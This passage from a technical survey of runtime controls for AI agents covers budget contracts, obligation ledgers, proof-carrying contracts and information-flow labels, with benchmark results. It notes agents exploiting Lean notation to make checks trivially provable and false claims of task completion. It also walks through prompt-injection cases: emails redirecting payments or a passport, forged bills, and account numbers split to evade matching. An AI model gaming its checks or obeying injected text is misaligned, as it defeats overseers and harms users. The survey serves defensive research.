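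In the experiments, when an answer broke a soft constraint, such as one against an unprofessional tone, AgentAssert prompted the model once for a corrected version, which replaced the original before the answer counted. It logged violations of hard constraints, the rules that were never supposed to be broken, but did not correct them.

The comparison with agents that had no contract is also hard to interpret. Only the contracted agents had the rules in their system prompt, so the results mix the effect of monitoring with the effect of telling an agent the rules. Bhardwaj reports that contracted agents detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the others missed, but this doesn't show that they committed fewer violations.

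In these experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer met the constraints, so the checks were subject to the variability of a model's judgments. The paper reports an overhead of under ten milliseconds per action. That figure can't include the judge, because the paper also puts a typical model call at 100 to 2,000 milliseconds.

### A contract for resources

An agent can cause expensive damage without taking any forbidden action. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the team received a bill of $47,000 for model use. Their contract has seven parts, shown here for an agent that reviews proposed changes to code:

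| Part | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A repository and the number of the proposed change | Can stop the work from starting |
| Output | A summary, a list of issues and a decision, with 80% of issues correctly identified | Judges the result |
| Skills | Reading code, but not making payments | Can block a call |
| Resources | 100,000 tokens and 50 external calls | Can block further steps once the agent reaches a limit |
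| Time | Ten minutes | Can block further steps once the time is up |
| Success criteria | A minimum score from several weighted conditions | Judges the result |
| Termination conditions | The user cancels, or a budget runs out | Ends the contract |

A contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The software can then release any unused resources and record why the work stopped.

### Dividing a budget between agents

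When an agent delegates work, Ye and Tan's conservation rule says that the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own. Consider a parent agent with 100,000 tokens. It gives 40,000 to a researcher and 35,000 to an analyst and keeps 25,000:

1. The parent tries to create a third sub-agent with 30,000 tokens. The software refuses, because only 25,000 are unallocated.
2. The researcher gives 15,000 of its tokens to a search agent and keeps 25,000. The parent's share doesn't change.
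3. The researcher and the search agent finish after using 28,000 tokens between them. The remaining 12,000 return to the parent, which now has 37,000, assuming that it has used none of its own.
4. The parent can now create the third sub-agent with 30,000 tokens and still have 7,000 left.

The software must subtract tokens from the available budget as soon as the parent allocates them. If it subtracted them only after they were used, all 100,000 would look available at step 1, and the parent could allocate the same tokens to several sub-agents. Ye and Tan suggest that the parent hold back 10–15% for coordination and surprises.

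### Why a budget can be overshot

The software gets a model call's token count only after the call finishes. Suppose the researcher has used 38,000 of its 40,000 tokens and starts a call that uses 9,000. The monitor correctly allows the call because the researcher is still under its limit, but the call brings the total to 47,000. The monitor can then only block the next call.

The allocations still add up to 100,000, so the parent has followed the conservation rule. But if the analyst and the parent also use everything they have, actual use will reach 107,000.

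In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, three agents researched 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the allocations never exceeded the total budget. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

A deployer can prevent most of the overshoot by checking the worst case before each call. The software can count the tokens in the input and set a maximum length for the answer. With 2,000 tokens left, it would allow a call with 1,200 tokens of input and a maximum of 800 for the answer, and refuse one with 6,000 tokens of input. The limit will cut some answers short, and the check will block some calls that would have fitted within the budget. Ye and Tan would like model providers to let customers reserve tokens in advance and interrupt an answer partway through.

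Payment limits don't have this problem. The transfer amount is one of the call's arguments, so the enforcement point can add it to the total before any money moves.

### What the budgets achieved

In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The contract set a limit of 50,000 tokens, but the reported average and variance imply that no contracted run reached it, so the reduction must have come from the other differences between the two groups. The contracted agents could revise their code at most three times instead of six, and they received messages showing how much of their budget remained.

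The contracted agents also solved fewer problems, 37 compared with 42. This difference isn't statistically significant, but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

The contracts were more clearly useful against runaway behaviour. In a separate experiment with 24 crisis-communication tasks, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

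### Tying each action to an open obligation

A budget limits how much an agent does, but an agent can send money to an attacker well within its budget. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires each action to serve a step of the user's task. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract with four parts:

- MAY lists the permitted tools and targets and the maximum number of calls.
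- MUST lists the required steps, called obligations, and the order they depend on.
- BIND specifies where each sensitive argument, such as a recipient or an amount, has to come from.
- VERIFY states what has to be true after an action.

The first three can block a call, while VERIFY is used to check what the call did. Ordinary code checks the contract for faults such as circular dependencies and then enforces it.

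In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. A ledger records which obligations are open, what evidence the system has accepted and how many calls remain:

1. The search is open, but sending the report has to wait. If the agent proposed an email now, the enforcement point would refuse it.
2. The search returns the owner's address, along with injected text that asks for the report to go elsewhere. The ledger accepts the address as evidence because it comes from the required tool, query and field. The agent can still read the injected text, but can't use it to justify a recipient.
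3. The sending obligation opens and the agent proposes an email. The enforcement point checks that the email serves this obligation, that the evidence supports the recipient and that the budget allows another call.
4. The enforcement point issues a certificate for that exact call. The certificate works once, so a second email or a different recipient needs a new decision.
5. After the mail service responds, the ledger closes the obligation only if the call matched the certificate and succeeded. The system rejects any claim that the task is complete while a required step remains open.

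If a call fits the task but lacks evidence for one of its arguments, the enforcement point reports the missing item so the agent can look for it.

### How TraceGrant performed

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 9.6% without a defence. The agent completed 80.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 85.3%, and the average run took 30.2 seconds instead of 22.9. None of the 400 attacks on ASB succeeded either, but Liao and colleagues fixed the list of permitted tools before the benchmark added the attacker's tools, so the list could not include them.

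The researchers also submitted 82 forbidden calls directly to the enforcement point. It rejected all of them, while a version without the runtime checks rejected only 11.4%. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, removing those checks raised attack success only to 0.76%, because the model rarely proposed a harmful call.

Checks after an action run too late to prevent it, but they can catch false claims that a task is complete. In another set of tests, the researchers introduced faults such as failed calls and changed arguments. The system accepted 58.2% of false completion claims when the ledger closed obligations as soon as a call went out, and none with the full checks. A user who knows that a payment failed can still do something about it.

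The researchers designed 100 attacks with full knowledge of TraceGrant's workings, and two succeeded. One used AgentDojo's bill-paying task and put the attacker's account number and a false amount in the bill. Because the evidence came from the right source, the enforcement point issued a valid certificate for a payment to the attacker, even though the evidence was false.

In the other attack, a landlord's notice contained a new rent and an attacker's account number. The contract required evidence for the amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional argument of the payment tool. Liao and colleagues had earlier compared 97 generated contracts with hand-written references and found none that allowed too much. The rent attack suggests the references may have overlooked the same argument. Requiring evidence for every argument that affects where money goes would close that gap, but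 the forged bill would still pass.

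## Contracts that require a proof for each action

TraceGrant's enforcement point determines whether a call fits the contract. In another design, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that its action complies with the contract, and the enforcement point only checks the proof. This shifts most of the work to the agent, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

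### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour comes from work on running untrusted programs. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) considers an operating system that receives a program from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. After checking the proof, the operating system can run the program without monitoring it.

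Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out the method in more detail. One of his examples is a short routine, written by hand in assembly language, that adds up the numbers in a list. It has to run inside a larger system without reading memory it shouldn't. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier uses a fixed procedure to turn the code and the safety policy into one logical statement. If the statement is true, the code is safe.
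2. The supplier finds a proof of the statement, which may take a long time or need human help.
3. The recipient derives the statement again from the code it received and checks the proof against it.
4. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes.

The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the code is still safe. But the recipient must trust its own checking software and the safety policy.

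This method suits a finished program, but an agent has none to prove safe because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) borrows the idea more loosely, for agents that repair data pipelines under correctness checks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) applies the idea to tool calls. Its framework, PC2, requires a new proof before every call but no proof about the agent's overall plan or reasoning.

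### The six parts of a contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent and has no reason to trust it, so that agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that also enforces the contract. Before signing, both parties verify which software the Airlock is running.

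| Part | What it specifies | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| State | The facts the contract deals with | Money committed, bookings, hotel ratings, recipients of the passport, the visa's status and the time |
| Constraint | What must hold at every moment while the contract is active | At most 2,000 EUR committed, including fees; hotels rated at least 7 out of 10; the passport disclosed only to the consulate |
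| View | What the agent can see of the state | The task's records and downloaded messages, but not the passport's contents |
| Tools | The calls the agent may request | `rate`, `book`, `download_mail`, `sendPassport` and `settle` |
| System controller | A routine that only the Airlock can run, which starts the contract and keeps it compliant between calls | Closes the contract if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |
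| Stopping test | Whether the contract is inactive | True before the contract starts and after it closes |

The Airlock also holds the passport and a 300 EUR payment for the agency, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives this payment if it completes the job; otherwise the controller refunds it to the family.

Each tool has a model of every state that could arise during a call, including errors, timeouts, half-finished operations and changes other people make in the meantime. For example, the model for sending a document has to include the possibility that the recipient gets it even though the mail service reports an error.

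### How the Airlock derives the statement

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock combines the constraint, the tool's model and the agent's view into the statement that the agent must prove. In its simplest form, the statement is:

```
For every active state s that matches the view and satisfies the constraint:
    the model allows at least one state during the call, and
    every state the model allows satisfies the constraint.
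```

The first line deals with hidden information. If several situations would look the same to the agent, the proof has to cover all of them.

The second line rules out a model that allows no states for some unusual input. For that input, the third line would be true automatically because no state could violate the constraint, and the agent could then run a call whose effects nobody had described.

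The statement is a precondition for the call, but nobody has to write it by hand. The paper proves that the precondition is no stricter than necessary. Any other safe rule that uses the same view and models can allow only calls that meet it.

A request goes through the Airlock like this:

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent submits a tool call, a proof, the number of the view it used and an allowance, which is the number of controller steps the proof can tolerate.
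3. The Airlock forms the statement and checks the proof against it. The controller keeps running in the meantime.
4. If the proof is valid and the allowance hasn't run out, the Airlock runs the call once. The controller then takes a step and the Airlock publishes a new view.
5. If the proof is invalid, nothing runs. The agent receives the reason and can correct the proof or choose another action.

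The allowance is needed because the state can change while the agent looks for a proof. The full statement requires the call to be safe from every state that the permitted number of controller steps could produce. A larger allowance gives the agent more time, but the proof must then cover more states. If another tool call runs first, the agent must base its request on a newer view.

### Two bookings under the budget

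Suppose the agent has booked one night at Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 EUR. Its next step is to book the second night at another hotel with a high enough rating. The amount in a `book` call is the most the hotel may charge, including fees.

For a booking of 1,100 EUR, the committed total during the call is either still 900 EUR or 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 EUR, and neither exceeds the budget. The booking doesn't disclose the passport, and the hotel's rating is on record, so the agent can prove that the constraint holds throughout the call.

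For a booking of 1,200 EUR, the model allows a state with a total of 2,100 EUR, so the statement is false. A sound checker won't accept any proof of it, however long the agent searches. The Airlock rejects the call because the call has no valid proof, so it doesn't need to work out that the booking is too expensive.

The constraint keeps the agent within budget but doesn't make it plan well. The 1,100 EUR booking, for example, complies but leaves nothing for the third night. If the agent made that booking and couldn't complete the trip, the family would get back the 300 EUR payment at the deadline. But the contract's listed terms don't provide for cancelling the two bookings, so the family could be left with 2,000 EUR of commitments and an incomplete trip.

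### Stopping an attack without detecting it

The agent then downloads its email. The sender of one message claims to be the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent treats the message as genuine and requests `sendPassport("x@visa.io")`.

For the Airlock to accept this call, the agent would have to prove that only the consulate could receive the passport at any point during the call. The tool's model includes a state in which x@visa.io has received it, so the statement is false and the Airlock rejects the call. Like any check on recipients, this works without detecting the attack. The agent can't paste the passport into a different message either, because the Airlock holds the document and never shows the agent its contents.

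The contract also limits how far the agency can act in its own interest. The agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there before the hotel has a rating. The Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. When it requests another, it gets the same recorded rating.

However, the contract sets only a minimum rating. If Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have chosen it over a better and cheaper hotel. An injected message could steer the agent to any hotel that meets the minimum.

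The agent uses `settle` to collect the agency's 300 EUR. While the visa is pending, the agent can't prove that the job is complete. Once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock starts the payment without asking the family. The family therefore can't withhold money that the agency has earned.

### What the theorems guarantee

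The first main theorem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is that, for any agent and any sequence of requests and proofs, the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, including during calls. The argument takes each operation in turn. The controller starts the contract in a compliant state, each later controller step keeps it compliant, and each accepted proof shows that the next call will keep it compliant.

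Another theorem covers how a standard contract ends. It may never start because its starting conditions aren't met, it may settle with its goal achieved, or the controller may terminate it for an agreed reason. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will finish the work or that a bank will complete a transfer. Schneider's monitors had the same limitation.

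The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets the agent prove that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can cause | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| Control | The controller starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant | The controller waits too long to close the contract before its deadline |
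| Correct execution | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call it checked | A fault changes 1,100 EUR to 1,200 EUR after the check |
| Fidelity | The recorded state correctly describes the world | The record shows a room as held after the hotel has given it away |
| Adequacy | Complying with the contract gives the parties the protection and result they wanted | The three nights are in three different countries |
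| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has the payment password and pays a hotel directly |

The first four assumptions are enough to prove that the recorded state always satisfies the constraint. Fidelity and adequacy extend the result to the real world. Isolation lets engineers justify the tool models once and use them with any agent. If the agent could make payments outside the Airlock, the models would have to include those payments, and proving any call safe might become impossible.

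The assumptions require a lot from the software, the hotels, the payment provider and the people who wrote the contract, but they don't require the agent to be honest or competent.

### From the record to the world

A proof that the recorded spending is within budget doesn't show what the hotels will charge. The paper closes this gap with a payment ledger. Before asking the payment provider to authorise a booking, the Airlock records the largest amount it could cost. The order matters because the provider may charge the account before its reply arrives. For each payment, two inequalities must hold:

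```
amount charged ≤ limit set with the provider ≤ amount reserved in the ledger
```

Adding up all the payments shows that total charges can't exceed total reservations, which the constraint keeps within 2,000 EUR. Engineers can verify the cap on reservations by examining the Airlock's own software, but keeping charges within reservations depends on the provider enforcing its limits.

Suppose the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%. The Airlock then has to reserve 945 EUR for the first booking and 1,155 EUR for the second, a total of 2,100 EUR, so the agent can no longer prove that the second booking complies. If nobody knows about the 5% tolerance, the Airlock will accept a valid proof and the family may still go over budget.

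An authenticated booking confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may still give the room away. After a cancellation, the record is still true if it means "the service confirmed this booking on Monday", but false if it means "the hotel is holding this room". The family presumably wants the room to be held, which requires a commitment from the hotel as well as a correct record.

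Adequacy is harder to establish because it depends on what people want. The paper gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every call can then have a valid proof even if the resulting trip is useless.

If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. The parties have to decide whether that company may see confidential information.

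### Is this less work than writing a policy?

The paper argues that whoever writes a policy has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. With a PC2 contract, the writer specifies what must remain true, and the agent does the reasoning for each call. For example, a policy could protect the 2,000 EUR budget by capping each of the three nights at 600 EUR, but it would then reject a trip whose nights cost 900, 500 and 500 EUR. PC2 would allow that trip because the total, 1,900 EUR, is within the budget.

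But a better policy would add each new booking to the running total and compare the result with 2,000 EUR. This is the same calculation that the proof contains, and it would also allow the trip. Ordinary code could also check the passport's recipient and the hotel's recorded rating, so the travel contract shows how the proofs work but doesn't show a need for them.

The case for proofs is stronger when no program can decide in general whether a call is safe. Any fixed rule that a program can evaluate must then reject some safe calls, but an agent may be able to prove that a particular one is safe. The paper doesn't work through an example of such a contract.

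Its most demanding example is a budget for cloud computing, where the bill keeps rising while the agent's jobs run and shutting them down takes time. Under the constraint, the current bill plus the charging rate multiplied by the shutdown time must stay within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 EUR, the bill is 900 EUR and shutdown takes five minutes. The agent could run jobs costing 10 EUR a minute, which need a reserve of 50 EUR, but not jobs costing 25 EUR a minute, which need 125 EUR. The check is again simple arithmetic, but the contract's author still had to foresee the danger and include the shutdown reserve.

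PC2 may well take less work than writing a policy and proving that every call it allows is safe, but most of the rule systems described earlier don't include such a proof. PC2 takes more work than writing an ordinary rule, because somebody has to define the state, describe everything each tool might do, design the controller and justify the assumptions. The guarantee can fail without warning if a tool's model leaves out a possible effect, and the agent can't prove that useful calls are safe if the model includes too many effects.

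Reusable modules could reduce this work. The paper proposes packaging a service's tools with their models and guarantees, so that many contracts could use the same payment module. It proves that these guarantees still hold when modules run together, provided neither module causes changes the other's model doesn't allow for. Each new contract still needs its own constraint and controller, and an argument that it protects what the parties care about. The paper also suggests that AI systems could draft contracts and look for outcomes that comply with a contract yet nobody wants. It leaves developing and testing these uses to later work.

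### A model's verdict inside a proof

Before signing, the parties choose a language model and a prompt to rate each hotel from its photos and reviews. The contract takes the model's rating as given, so the proof for Hotel Aurora shows that its recorded rating is 8, but not that the hotel is good.

A hotel could write its description to influence the rating, much as an attacker could write text to manipulate Google's model judge. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a better one, but it also preserves a mistaken high rating. The paper recommends testing the rating procedure on borderline and adversarial examples before signing. The budget and passport clauses don't depend on the rating, so manipulating it can't make the Airlock accept an overspend or send the passport elsewhere.

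### What Lean has checked and what remains untested

The researchers wrote the framework's definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. This makes an error in the mathematics much less likely, but it doesn't show that a real payment provider enforces its limits or that a particular Airlock is properly isolated.

PC2 uses Lean to check the agent's proofs as well, so its guarantees depend on Lean's kernel, which does the checking. According to Lean (2026), the kernel is small and has several independent implementations, so disagreements between them can expose bugs. An Airlock could require several kernels to accept each proof, and the combined check would then be sound as long as at least one kernel was sound.

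The checker must also check the right statement. Agents using another Lean submission system have exploited notation changes that altered a statement's meaning. At the extreme, such a change could turn "this call stays within budget" into "true", which is trivial to prove. The Airlock avoids this by forming the statement itself from the signed contract. *SafeVerify*, a separate tool, addresses the same problem by comparing submitted Lean files with a fixed specification. It guards against added axioms (statements accepted without proof) and code that manipulates Lean's environment, which the Lean compiler alone may miss.

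The Airlock has been implemented, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports no costs or success rates with real agents. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs. PC2 therefore has much less practical evidence behind it than ContrAgent or TraceGrant, whose developers tested them on agent benchmarks.

The largest unknown is whether agents can find the proofs in time. No general method can prove or disprove every statement that a contract might produce, and even when a proof exists, the agent may not find it before its allowance runs out. Language models have become much better at formal proofs, and many calls would need only simple arithmetic, so the approach is plausible for routine payments. With harder contracts, an agent might comply fully but get very little done because it can't find the proofs it needs.

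The paper recommends measuring how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire, and how much overhead the whole system adds compared with other controls on the same tasks. It also recommends adversarial tests of whether contracts capture what people intended, and reporting completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls.

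## Tracking where data came from

A proof can show that a payment stays within budget, but not that the account number is the one the user meant. TraceGrant handles this by specifying, for each task, where each sensitive argument must come from. A more general method, called information-flow control, marks data with its origin when the agent first reads it and keeps the mark attached while the agent uses the data. The enforcement point can then check the origin before a call runs.

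### One account number, two origins

Suppose an agent proposes to send 240 EUR to account 4471. In one run, the user typed that account number into the request. In another, the user asked only for a summary of new mail, and the agent found the number in an email the user hasn't read. The two calls are identical, so a rule that looks only at the tool and its arguments has to treat them the same way. Tracking the number's origin separates them in four steps:

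1. Sources. The harness records how each piece of text arrived, such as through the user's request or a tool that reads mail.
2. Labels. It labels the request "user" and the email "external".
3. Propagation. A copy of a value keeps the value's label. A value made from several others gets the label of the least trusted one.
4. Final check. The policy requires the recipient of a payment to come from the user, so the enforcement point compares the label on the account number with that requirement.

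| | The user typed the number | The number came from the unread email |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | 240 EUR to account 4471 | 240 EUR to account 4471 |
| Label on the account number | User | External |
| Label the policy requires | User | User |
| Decision | The payment runs | The enforcement point blocks it |

The enforcement point blocks the payment because anybody can send an email and the user never asked to pay that account. It does this even if the email is genuine and the account belongs to a plumber who is owed the money.

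### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the use of such labels to Dorothy Denning's work in 1976. Denning arranged them in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that covers both. A system can therefore always work out the label for combined data. For example, a report that draws on a public file and a secret file is secret. Kenneth Biba's integrity rules, also from the 1970s, apply similar reasoning to trust and stop less trusted information from influencing more trusted information.

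*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that gives an agent's data both a trust label and a secrecy label. The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The secrecy label can list the people who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a merger plan, and Ben, Carla and Dana may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The enforcement point would block an email that sends this summary to Dana.

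Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trust policy allows an action with consequences only if the decision to call the tool and all of its arguments are trusted. The secrecy policy allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient may read it. With only the secrecy policy, an injected instruction could make the agent send an email, but the policy would limit what the email could disclose and to whom.

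### When one email makes everything untrusted

Propagating labels is simple when a program copies a value from one place to another. It is harder with a language model, which reads the whole conversation and writes new text. Code outside the model can't tell which parts of the conversation influenced a particular argument. The cautious approach is to give the whole conversation one label and apply that label to everything the model writes.

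Under this approach, one external email makes every later call untrusted. If the agent summarises the user's mail and then tries to pay an account the user typed, the enforcement point blocks the payment, even though the email had nothing to do with it.

FIDES avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails, to be sent to Ben on Slack:

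1. The planning model calls the tool that reads mail. FIDES stores the text of the emails in variables and shows the model only their names.
2. The planning model asks a second model to summarise the contents of the variables. The second model has no tools, and FIDES stores its summary in another variable.
3. The planning model proposes a message to Ben and gives the variable's name as the text. FIDES fills in the summary, checks the labels and sends the message.

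The planning model never reads the emails, so they can't influence its choice of tool or recipient. The summary is still untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message. An injected instruction could make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, but couldn't change who receives it.

FIDES hides a result only if reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model therefore still receives trusted details, such as the date of a bank transaction, while an untrusted description of the same transaction stays in a variable.

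Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy can then let the planning model act on the answer, because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker could still change the answer by sending a fake meeting request.

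### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic planner that puts every tool result directly into the conversation. The table gives utility when there were no attacks:

| Setting | Basic planner, no policy checks | Basic planner with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
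| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks cut the basic planner's average utility across the four settings from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools were allowed to use untrusted data, so hiding that data only made the tasks harder. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

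In the attack tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner without checks. Only 21 succeeded against FIDES without checks, so hiding the text stopped most attacks even without policy checks. With checks, none succeeded against either planner. AgentDojo still counted three successes against FIDES in the Slack setting, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting the runs. In some of the excluded cases, AgentDojo had counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call.

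The researchers labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. It would have to either label more data as untrusted, which could lower utility, or risk missing a field.

### A label for each argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to affect what the email says but shouldn't affect who receives it. If the page contains an injected instruction, the agent might send the summary to an attacker instead. The email to the boss and the email to the attacker would both contain text from the page, so a control that only checks whether a tool call contains untrusted data must block both or allow both.

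Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role. A recipient, web address or bank account is a target, while the body of a message is content. Passwords and commands have their own roles, as do arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. Each role has a minimum level of trust and can also exclude particular origins. PACT has four trust levels, from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user, tool outputs and external material. When the agent combines values, PACT applies this rule:

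```
origins of the new value = all the origins of its parts
trust in the new value   = the lowest trust among its parts
```

PACT checks every argument against its role before a call runs, and one failure normally blocks the call. In the payment example, the account number is a target and the payment reference is content. An email could therefore supply the reference but not the account number.

PACT also keeps track of a value's origins from one tool call to the next. Otherwise, an agent could copy an attacker's address from a web page into its notes, read it back later and treat it as its own trusted data. In controlled tests, switching off this tracking reduced the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%. Removing the roles left security unchanged but reduced utility from 100% to 40%.

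The controlled tests supplied PACT with correct labels. On AgentDojo, it had to infer the roles and origins using text matching, fixed rules and a language model. With three of the five agent models, it stopped all the attacks and had a utility of 38.1% to 46.4%. This was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than the utility of CaMeL, which separates the planning model from the processing of untrusted results.

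However, with three of the five models, the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals, so PACT stopped one to three more attacks, while utility fell by 4 to 13 points. For the other two models, the paper reports that PACT stopped 96.3% of attacks in its text but 100% in its results table.

FIDES can check the arguments of a call separately, although Fan and colleagues describe it as a control on whole calls. Because variables keep their own labels, a FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. The policies in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests did not check arguments in this way, so the results don't show how well such a policy would work.

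### Outside influence is too common to forbid

PACE, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe, also records a separate origin for each argument. When the agent proposes a call, the software around it compares the arguments with values it has already recorded. If an argument matches one, it inherits that value's history. PACE then makes two checks:

- The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, such as an irreversible one. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call.
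- The effect check works out what the call would do and compares this with what the user's request authorises.

The researchers tested the checks separately on a sample of cases from several benchmarks, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. These are the results for the AgentDojo cases:

| Checks in use | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check | 0% | 64.6% |
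| Both | 0% | 65.2% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped every attack, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work, because ordinary tasks often contain a route from outside text to an action. On the AgentDyn cases, the path check alone reduced utility to zero. In the full system, the effect check can override a block when the user's request covers the action.

Li and colleagues found no security benefit unique to the full combination. This is a strong argument against blocking every consequential call that outside text might have influenced. Tracking origins may still be useful, because the effect check also uses the arguments' origins.

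Li and colleagues report that, on the full AgentDojo benchmark, PACE cut the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 48.0% to 0% with Qwen and from 100% to 8.1% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Utility fell by no more than three percentage points on any of the full benchmarks. In the smaller sample, however, the full system reduced utility on AgentDyn from 66.7% to 33.3%. The sample had a different mixture of tasks, so how much PACE reduces utility may depend heavily on the work an agent does.

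PACE's strongest formal guarantee is that no recorded route from untrusted data to an unsafe effect stays open. The guarantee applies to a strict version of PACE, which the researchers didn't test. The tested version can reopen such a route when the effect check overrides a block.

### Asking the agent for its sources

A system can also ask the agent where an argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds fields to every tool's description. For each argument, the agent has to name the source and report whether it copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it. The harness removes these fields before the tool runs, so the tool needs no changes.

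Agent-Sentry then checks the call in up to three layers:

1. A classifier compares the pattern of tools and sources with patterns from earlier runs. It can allow the call, block it or pass it on as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous calls, ordinary code looks for the sensitive arguments in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs and checks that they have trusted sources.
3. A language model judges any call that is still unresolved by comparing it with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

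This lets Agent-Sentry treat the same value differently in different tasks. In one test setting, the user wants to email a contact called Lily in some tasks, while in others an injected instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of approved addresses can't handle both cases. In the injected case, Agent-Sentry detects that Lily's address came from a tool's output, and the judge then finds that the user never asked to email anyone.

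But the agent's report may be wrong. The model might make a mistake, or an instruction in an email might cause it to name the user as the source of an account number. Agent-Sentry therefore checks the report against the text it has recorded. If the agent reports copying a number from a trusted source, the software searches that source. If the number is missing there but appears in an earlier untrusted result, the software counts this as a sign of an attack. It also searches untrusted results for each value, regardless of the agent's report, and treats unidentified sources as hostile.

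These searches compare text, so they work best for values that the agent copied exactly. An attacker could split an account number across two sentences for the agent to join, and the complete number might then match neither sentence. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their checks reduce reliance on the agent's own report but don't remove it. They suggest tracking sources with a separate model or training the agent to report them more accurately.

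In the headline results for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but Sequeira and Iqbal built its rules from the same recorded runs used in this test. On runs held back from building the rules, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. A version with a trained classifier instead of rules allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs, probably because it had too few legitimate examples to learn from.

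On the researchers' own larger benchmark, the trained version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. The language-model judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs, but only with a carefully tuned prompt. With a basic prompt, it blocked 75.5% of attacks. The earlier layers also save time, since the judge takes 1.2 seconds per call and the trained version needed it for only 3.1% of decisions.

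### When the agent rewrites the text

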